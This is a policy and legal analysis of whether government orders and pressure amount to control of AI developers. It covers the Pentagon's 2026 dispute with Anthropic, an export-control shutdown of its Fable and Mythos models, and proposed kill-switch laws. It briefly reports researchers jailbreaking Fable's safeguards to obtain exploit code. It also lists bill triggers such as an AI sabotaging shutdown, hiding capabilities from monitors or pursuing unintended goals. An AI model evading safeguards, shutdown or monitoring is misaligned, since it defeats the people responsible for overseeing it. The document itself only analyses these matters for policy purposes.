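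The Court ruled six to three against the government in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on 2 June. The companies got their mills back after 55 days, and the steelworkers went on strike for seven weeks.

Whether the 55-day seizure was a management takeover depends on how much weight one gives to unused authority. During the first few weeks, Sawyer had authority over every important decision, and the executives had formally agreed to exercise their own on his behalf. That is enough to meet the threshold in law. But the decision to keep producing is the only important one he is known to have changed. The seizure is best treated as a borderline case. An AI developer whose executives stayed on under similar orders would also be a borderline case until the government overruled them on an important decision.

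### What *Youngstown* allows a president to do

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court starts from the rule that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised this seizure. Two laws allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies during labour disputes and decided against it.

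The government's only remaining argument was that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, who must be able to keep weapons production going. Black replied that this power does not extend to taking private property to stop a labour dispute at home. He reasoned that deciding whether the state should run the mills was lawmaking, which is Congress's job.

The three dissenters thought this left the president too weak in an emergency. Chief Justice Fred Vinson pointed out that Congress had approved the military programmes that depended on steel, and that Truman had reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and promised to accept its decision. Congress did nothing. Vinson thought the president was preserving the military programmes until Congress could act.

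Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson thought that a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and he described three situations:

1. **Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication.** The president's authority is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and everything Congress can delegate to him. A challenger would usually have to show that the federal government as a whole has no right to do it.
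2. **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden the act.** The president has to rely on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority. The outcome is likely to depend on events and on how urgent the need is.
3. **Congress has opposed the act, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the matter.

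Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had set other procedures for taking property, and Truman had not followed them.

Suppose a president ordered the commerce secretary to run Anthropic without a new law. Anthropic's lawyers would argue that the case falls into the third category because Congress has already decided what the government may demand from industry, for example in the Defense Production Act, and a takeover goes beyond that. The government would answer that the case falls into the second category because Congress has never considered the seizure of an AI developer. Anthropic would have the stronger argument if the seizure resembled the one in 1952, but a severe emergency could make a court more cautious.

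*Youngstown* limits presidents much more than it limits the state. Congress could authorise a seizure as quickly as the British Parliament did at Scunthorpe, although the Constitution would still require compensation for any property the government took. The ruling also does little for a company that gives in to pressure without suing. Even if a company sues, the government may run it for weeks before a court ends the seizure. At an AI developer, that could be long enough to cancel or force a release.

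### Signs of a completed management takeover

| | British Steel | Nexperia | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | US steel mills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the new authority | Business minister | Court and its appointees | Federal agency | Commerce secretary |
| Chief executive | New interim appointee | Suspended | Replaced | Stayed on |
| What the owners kept | Shares, hope of compensation | Shares without votes | Shares without votes or dividends | Shares, boards and possible dividends |
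| Length | 15 months | Over 13 months by mid-November 2026 | Over 17 years by the end of 2025 | 55 days |
| How it ended | State ownership | Still in force | Still in force at the end of 2025 | Court returned the mills |

Despite these differences, all four cases share several signs.

**The managers had a new superior.** They had answered to the owners or the owners' board. Afterwards, they had to follow a minister, cabinet secretary, agency or court appointee, even if the owners wanted something else. This is the most important sign because it shows who would prevail in a disagreement.

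**The owners kept their property but could not use it to regain control.** Jingye, Wingtech and the mortgage companies' shareholders could not install their own managers. The steel companies still had their boards, but those boards could not lawfully overrule Sawyer. Continued ownership of all the shares is therefore weak evidence against a takeover. Arbitrators took the same view in cases where Iran had appointed temporary managers.

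Control passed to the appointed managers on a known date, within hours or days of a law, court ruling or signed order. When a government gains influence gradually through contracts and advice, it is much harder to identify the day the owners lost final authority.

Most people kept doing the same work. Steelworkers still made steel, and mortgage staff still bought mortgages. Researchers at an AI developer could also carry on with their existing work.

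The signs that vary are still useful, though none is necessary. Replacing the chief executive is strong evidence of a takeover, but the steel companies' presidents stayed. Barring the owner's representatives from the premises, as happened at Scunthorpe, makes it very hard for the owner to interfere, but the American agency did not need to do this. State funding can give a government a second way to control managers, as it did at British Steel, but governments also fund many companies that they do not run. A long duration makes a takeover more certain, but it was clear who was running Fannie Mae well before seventeen years had passed.

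A management takeover is complete once the managers must obey the government rather than the owners on most important matters, the owners cannot replace them, and the company has begun to comply. British Steel met these conditions within days, long before the state owned it, and the mortgage companies met them immediately. Nexperia did not meet them, because its new managers answered to a court. The steel mills met them in law, but their executives only had to choose between the government and the owners on whether to continue production.

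The quickest way to apply this to a government intervention at an AI developer is to ask who can dismiss the chief executive immediately. If a minister or agency can, and the board can neither prevent the dismissal nor choose the successor, the owners have lost control of the company's management, even if they still hold their shares.

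## Orders and pressure on management's decisions

In early 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic give up one of its rules. It first applied pressure as a customer, then threatened to use its legal powers. Governments often influence companies in these ways, and the influence can be strong without amounting to management. No official in Washington can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, for example.

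If a company refuses a government that is only a customer, the government can buy from somebody else. A government that pressures the company can also make refusal expensive, for example by scaring away other customers, but the company can accept the loss and stand by its decision. A government has taken over a decision when its choice goes into effect despite the company's refusal, or when refusing would ruin the company.

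### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, began using national security versions of Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

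Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. The war secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that the president and the public, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces operate. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand.

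Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, also objected to a supplier's "private veto over lawful operations".

The accusation is partly right, because Anthropic wanted to rule out two kinds of use in advance. But its usage policy was only a contract term. Once Claude was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials call them in real time to request exceptions. Such calls would have given Anthropic a say in individual operations. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operations beyond the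 usage policy.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve the military without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused two days later. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

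The two threats contradicted each other, since the designation implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and using the Act implied that it was essential to it. Hegseth chose the designation, so no court has decided what the government could have forced Anthropic to do under the Act.

### What a priority order can require

The Act's best-known power lets the government jump the queue. It works roughly like this:

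1. The president, or a department acting for him, decides that an order is necessary or appropriate for national defence and that the company is capable of filling it.
2. An official places a "rated" order, which states its priority and a delivery date.
3. The company must accept the order and fill it before any ordinary order that would delay it. It may not charge more or impose worse terms than it would for a comparable ordinary order.
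4. The company may refuse on a few grounds, for example if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or if it does not supply the item. The Commerce Department, which runs the system for most industrial goods, can override some of these refusals.
5. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, with a penalty of up to a year in prison, a $10,000 fine or both. A company that obeys is not liable for damages if it has to break another customer's contract.

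This is a power to direct, because the government can make a company serve a customer it would rather turn away, but it is much narrower than the power to manage. The Act excludes employment contracts from priority orders, so officials could not use such an order to make a researcher stay. The Act also does not let the government put an official in charge of a company. It originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power, granted in 1950, lapse in 1953.

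President Biden's 2023 order on AI also used the Act to gather information, requiring developers to report safety-test results and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review. These reports show officials what a company is doing but don't give them control over its decisions.

### Could an order change Claude or its terms?

If the department had placed a rated order for an existing Claude model without the two restrictions, Anthropic could have pointed to the rule about regular terms of sale, since its policy for the department had always contained both restrictions. The government could have answered that "terms of sale" covers matters such as price, not how the buyer uses the product. It could also have cited the president's power under the Act to allocate services on conditions he considers necessary. The result is hard to predict because officials have mostly used the Act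 to obtain goods sooner, not to rewrite the seller's terms.

Removing the restrictions from the contract might not have been enough, because Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests, whatever the contract allows. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer and disclaims legal expertise, imagines the government demanding an equally capable model without those refusals. jhallard expects the company to reply that no such product exists, and that the government can't specify one because nobody fully understands how a model's values and intelligence affect each other.

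Lawyers could dispute such a demand on at least two grounds:

- **Whether the Act covers it.** A company may refuse an order for something it does not supply. The government would reply that Anthropic retrains models all the time, and that the Act's definition of services includes work needed to develop critical technology.
- **Whether the Constitution allows it.** Anthropic could argue that the values it trains into Claude are its own expression, and that the government can't compel it to express different ones. The government would say it was ordering a tool for its own use and was not making Anthropic endorse anything.

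Anthropic would have a stronger case against an order to retrain a model than against an order for an existing one, because retraining would require it to create something it had chosen not to make. In an emergency, a court might read the Act more broadly.

A government could gain more control over a developer by ordering in bulk. A developer has limited computing power, so a large enough set of rated orders would displace commercial customers and delay the next training run. Officials would then decide much of what the company did with its computers. As a safeguard against this, the Act requires the president to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defence before using these powers to control its general distribution in the civilian market. He must also find that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market.

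### The designation and the two courts

On 27 February, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

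In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that allow the department to exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and won in one but lost in the other, largely because the two laws are worded differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
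| What they may do, besides sabotage | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Latest ruling on the designation | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban and the first designation, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly and had not first given the company a chance to respond. Hegseth also had no authority to order contractors to stop all dealings with Anthropic. Michael's emails weakened the government's case. On 2 March he described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, and two days later he told Amodei "we are very close here" on a new contract.

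Lin concluded that the government had used "sovereign power, not contractual power". A dissatisfied customer can end its own contract but can't forbid other companies from dealing with the supplier. Her ruling therefore shows that the government acted as more than a buyer, but not that it managed Anthropic, which kept its two restrictions throughout.

Anthropic argued under *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, that Trump had no power to order all agencies to stop using its products. Lin rejected the claim, holding that Anthropic had not shown he clearly exceeded his authority. Trump's order covered the government's own purchases, unlike Truman's, which told private companies how to run their mills.

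The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on the second designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" to include training a model not to perform certain tasks, even in good faith. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic over the contract, not its public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, since it follows words such as "sabotage".

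The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. The Pentagon's spokesman said the ruling "completely validates" the Pentagon's position, and Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

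If the September ruling stands, the government can repeat the threat. National Law Review warns that officials could designate a software supplier merely because it can push out updates or cut off a customer for not paying. Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

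How well the threat works depends on what a company stands to lose. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, including 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department. It refused anyway, and the appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly climbed above $900 billion since the exclusion. A company that sold mainly to the military might not have been able to refuse.

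### What the government would have held if it had won

The government could have prevailed over Anthropic in several ways, and each would have affected different management decisions.

| Government victory | Decisions affected | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic accepts "all lawful uses" | Rules of use | The department and its contractors only |
| Hegseth's full ban on contractors takes effect | None transferred, but Anthropic loses customers | Every company that works with the military |
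| A priority order for an existing model, without the two restrictions | Choice of customers, rules of use | That order only |
| A priority order for a retrained model | Choice of customers, rules of use, a training run, a release | One model for one customer |

Even the last victory would have given the government some control over only four of the ten management decisions, and only for its own purchases. Anthropic's board and executives would still have decided who led the company, how it raised and spent money, whom it hired and what it sold to other customers. The government's authority would have been dominant on one issue but neither broad nor largely exclusive.

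It might not have lasted long either. jhallard expects a model to fall behind the best commercial ones within about three months, so a government that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep making demands. Each demand could slow the company's work or drive away the researchers needed to build the next model.

This may understate the defeat, because Anthropic told the court that giving up its essential restrictions would erode the purpose for which its founders had created it. If the government could overrule the company on that, perhaps it could overrule it on anything. But companies sometimes give way on a principle to keep a large customer, and can refuse the next demand. The case for calling it a larger defeat would be much stronger if a court had upheld an order to retrain Claude, because the government could then have demanded changes to each new model and would have held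 lasting power over part of Anthropic's research.

### When a board gives way without an order

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the White House influencing the appointment of a chief executive at Nvidia without invoking any law. Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, not a frontier AI developer. According to the roundup, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him.

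On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring Huang back. By 23 November it had reinstated him, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed directors to do it. Huang then faced two congressional hearings in early December, one in private. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the hearings did little to reassure lawmakers.

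There is a serious case for calling this control. Choosing the chief executive is one of the two most important management decisions, and the directors had publicly made the opposite choice six days earlier. Huang also has reason to be grateful to the president, so the president might now find it easier to get his way on other matters.

But the directors may have had their own reasons. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, and many shareholders presumably wanted him back. If much of that loss came before 17 November, it can't fully explain why the board changed its mind afterwards. Outsiders can't tell how much the president, investors and the directors' own second thoughts each contributed to the change.

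Even if the president's pressure was decisive, one success does not show that the president has the power to appoint. If the directors had refused, Huang would have remained out of office and they would have kept their seats. The government has leverage over Nvidia because it licenses the company's chip exports to China, but Lau and colleagues report no threat to withhold licences. OpenAI's employees and investors forced a similar reversal in 2023 without gaining any say over its budget or releases.

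Trump's record with other companies supports the same conclusion. Intel kept the chief executive he wanted removed, and Anthropic kept its restrictions. He succeeded at one company and failed at these two, so he has influence, but boards can evidently refuse him.

### General Motors and the power of a lender

State control therefore seems to require a power that the government can use repeatedly and the board cannot refuse. As the General Motors case shows, a board may be unable to refuse even when it has the legal right to.

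By early 2009 General Motors was surviving on federal loans, starting with $13.4 billion that the Bush administration had agreed in December 2008 to lend it. The loan terms required a credible restructuring plan and let the Treasury block large transactions outside the ordinary course of business. In late March, Steven Rattner, who led the Obama administration's work on the car industry, asked the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to step aside. Wagoner did, and Fritz Henderson, the company's president, replaced him.

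The government also rejected GM's restructuring plan and offered the company enough money for 60 days while it wrote a more drastic one. The board announced that it would nominate a slate of mostly new directors. President Obama said the government had no interest in running GM, and the company's managers kept handling its daily business. GM entered bankruptcy on 1 June. In July the Treasury received about 61% of the new company that took over GM's main operations.

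GM's directors could legally have kept Wagoner as chief executive, but the company would probably have run out of money. The government could apply the same pressure to the next decision because GM would soon need another payment. It had already used this pressure to influence the choice of chief executive, the make-up of the board and the restructuring plan. By the end of March, more than three months before it owned most of the shares, the government's authority over GM's largest decisions was close to dominant. The case for calling this state control is weaker on scope, because officials left most of the business to the managers.

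| Episode | What the government wanted | Likely cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | The chief executive's resignation | Unclear | He stayed, and the government later got shares |
| Anthropic, 2026 | An end to two restrictions | Lost contracts and customers | The company refused |
| Nvidia, 2026 | The chief executive's return | Unclear | The board agreed |
| General Motors, 2009 | A new chief executive and a harsher plan | Running out of money | The company agreed to both |

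An AI developer could end up in GM's position if it could no longer pay for the computing power it had promised to buy. In jhallard's scenario, a fight with the government makes investors nervous about political interference, the company struggles to raise capital, and the government guarantees its computing bills in exchange for board seats and closer oversight. The rescue might amount to state control, even though the pressure that began the dispute would not.

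Nvidia was not in that position in November 2026, so Huang's reinstatement is better evidence of influence than of control. That judgement should change if directors testify that they believed the company would lose its export licences if they refused, or if the board repeatedly reverses other important decisions at the president's request.

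## Orders to withdraw or shut down a model

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands in early 2026 and kept its two restrictions. It had much less choice in June, when the Commerce Department restricted its two newest models and the company switched them off within hours. Such an order is stronger than pressure from a customer because disobeying it can be a crime. On its face, it only stops a company from doing something. Whether it could amount to running the company depends on how much it stops, for how long, and what the government requires before the company can resume.

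### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade it to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence from his department and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

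Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The bureau doesn't have to write a general rule or consult the public first. It has sent these letters fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The June letter was far broader because it covered every foreign customer. It was also the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

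Lutnick's ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of obeying only by switching both models off for everyone, as it explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models kept running.

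The worldwide shutdown was therefore Anthropic's way of complying with a narrower order. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept its American business running. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) also allows that the shutdown may have served a political purpose.

### The disputed evidence

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

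David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, described the result as a working cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a news digest and a weaker source, reports officials' claim that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings. In that account, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing anything.

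Anthropic thought the danger was small. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but it named the models it had compared, so others with Amazon's report could check the results. The government has been less specific. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but S&P Global reported no findings from that evaluation. The government may also have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*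 (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it.

The dispute affects how widely governments could use such orders. Hoefer distinguishes two standards. A government could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, however common that capability is. The first standard would keep orders rare. The second would let officials restrict nearly every frontier model, but they could act before a new danger had spread too widely to reverse. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June order makes sense only under the second standard.

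### Partial access, then withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. For the next four days the government in effect chose who could use Mythos 5, though it could not make Anthropic serve anyone on the list.

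Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. In his letter he recorded three commitments from Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

The department kept the right to impose a licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

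Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with their tests, and computing power for government research. It was still coordinating with them on which other organisations could have Mythos.

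These concessions show how a veto can start to work like a power to direct a company. Lutnick never formally ordered Anthropic to build a classifier, but the company had a strong reason to build one while its best public model was offline. But the concessions all concerned security and testing, and Anthropic had been working with the government on such tests for nearly two years.

Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) listed no further step in late November. The threat remains and extends to other developers. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release. President Trump set up that system on 2 June through an executive order that expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

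### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Export-control law covers goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the United States. It also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Lutnick relied on both ideas. But Fable's users never receive the model. They send prompts and get answers, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its partners control.

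Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government plausibly had the authority. The weights are the technology itself, so a ban on giving them to foreigners fits the law well. Such a ban would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of a model's answers might also count as controlled technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks.

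The government could also point to distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If users can extract much of a model's ability this way, giving them access gives away part of the technology. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of distillation.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out several difficulties with the government's case:

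- The bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.
- The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it. Distillation involves a similar kind of laborious reconstruction.
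- One provision that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China. His order covered every foreign national, and he didn't identify any such use.

The House has also acted as though existing law does not cover remote access. In January 2026, it passed a bill to extend export controls to such access.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said "is informed" letters did not need one.

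The order was easiest to defend legally where it applied to employees who handle the weights, and hardest where it applied to ordinary users inside the United States. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted a judge to undo.

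The order's doubtful legal basis did little to weaken it while it lasted. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it, because disobeying it to test the law would have risked prosecution. Similarly, in 1952 the US government held the steel mills for weeks before the Supreme Court ruled that it had no right to seize them.

### What Anthropic's managers could still decide

If Sacks's account is right, officials wanted the model off the market, Anthropic wanted to keep it there, and the government's order prevailed within a day or so. The government's authority over the release of these two models was dominant. It was also exclusive, because Anthropic could not restore foreign access without permission.

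The order was narrow. It affected the release of the two models and the choice of customers for them, and it stopped foreign employees from working with them. The negotiations that followed changed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's board and executives kept control of the other large decisions, including who led the company, how it spent its money and what it trained next. They could also keep selling every older model.

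Eighteen days is a fairly long time for a model, though short for a company. If a model falls behind its best competitors in about three months, as jhallard estimated, Fable lost about a fifth of its time near the frontier. An order lasting all summer would have hurt Fable nearly as much as a permanent ban, but it still would not have given the government control of Anthropic.

The June order was therefore an intervention, well short of a takeover. The ban on foreign employees could have given Lutnick more control over the company than the ban on customers. If he had applied it to every model, including those still in training, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let many of its researchers do their jobs. He would then have had a say in hiring and model training, which a ban on sales would not give him.

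### The AI Kill Switch Act

Some members of Congress want to replace improvised letters with a permanent legal power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to slow or shut down an AI system. Lieu's office complained in a press release that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable and Mythos.

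In the draft that Lieu posted, dated 13 July, a company is covered if it meets all of these conditions:

- it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that includes one;
- it offers the system to others, for example through a hosted service;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

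The secretary would have to update these definitions every year, so coverage could widen or narrow without a new law. Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut down their systems.

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
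- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last of these could cover a great deal, because it requires no minimum harm and AI systems often pursue unintended goals in small ways. But the Fable case doesn't fit easily into any of them. The model did roughly what Amazon's researchers asked and apparently caused no damage, and the researchers may have been doing structured testing. A future commerce secretary who wanted to repeat the June order might still have to use export law.

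After an incident, the bill would let the homeland security secretary order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. An order could suspend particular accounts, cut off all users or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the model weights, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and officials would then check. The bill would not let officials take the weights or appoint a manager. It sets no end date for an order.

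A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC to review the order. An order could therefore keep a model offline for weeks before a judge ruled on it, as in the Fable case, but the company would at least know which court to go to and what the secretary had to prove.

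Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. That is less than it sounds for the largest developers. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year, or about

$65 billion / 365 ≈ $178 million a day.

The maximum fine would be about 11% of that. If a model brought in more than $20 million a day, a company that considered only the fine would do better to keep selling it. The same fine would ruin a company with $500 million a year in revenue, about $1.4 million a day.

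Apart from the fine, the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance, and few executives would defy a judge. Even so, Lutnick threatened criminal prosecution in his letter, while the bill has only civil penalties.

The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It appears to have gone no further by early December, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

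### European and British powers

Under Article 93 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can first evaluate the model and talk to the provider, and it can accept binding commitments instead of issuing an order. If the provider disobeys an order, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

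A model withdrawn from the EU would remain available elsewhere, and the developer could keep training its successor. Judged by its scope, this power is therefore further from managerial control than the American one was in practice.

In Britain, the Labour MP Sobel proposed in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* that regulations could let ministers order the shutdown of data centres and the AI systems running in them. Ministers could use this power only if an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer networks that posed a catastrophic risk. They would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If an operator did not comply, officials could close the premises and turn off the systems. The High Court could cancel the measures or award compensation.

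Shutting down a data centre stops everything in it, including any training. Before restarting, the operator might also have to take steps to prevent a recurrence. But an order would affect only British facilities, so a developer with computers abroad might carry on.

MPs debated Sobel's clause on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. His proposal suggests that the Commons had not adopted them.

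| Power | Trigger | What it can stop | Fixed end date? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department's judgement of risk | Access by foreign nationals | No | Used in June 2026, then withdrawn |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident | Use of a system, in part or entirely | No | Bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of duties or serious risk | Sale and supply in the EU | No | In force |
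| UK last-resort powers | Catastrophic risk to networks | AI systems and whole data centres | No | Proposal |

### When a shutdown amounts to control

A shutdown order looks like a pure veto. An aviation regulator that grounds a type of aircraft does not take over the airlines that fly it. Even an order to close a whole company takes authority away from its managers without giving it to anyone else.

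The opposing argument is that a broad enough order would give the state control of an AI developer, because the developer mostly sells access to its models. If an order covered all of a company's current and future models indefinitely, the company would have no customers and could not plan releases. It would have little reason to train another model, and nobody would invest. The executives could still hire lawyers and dismiss staff, but they could decide nothing important without the state. A minister who appointed one director would have far less influence.

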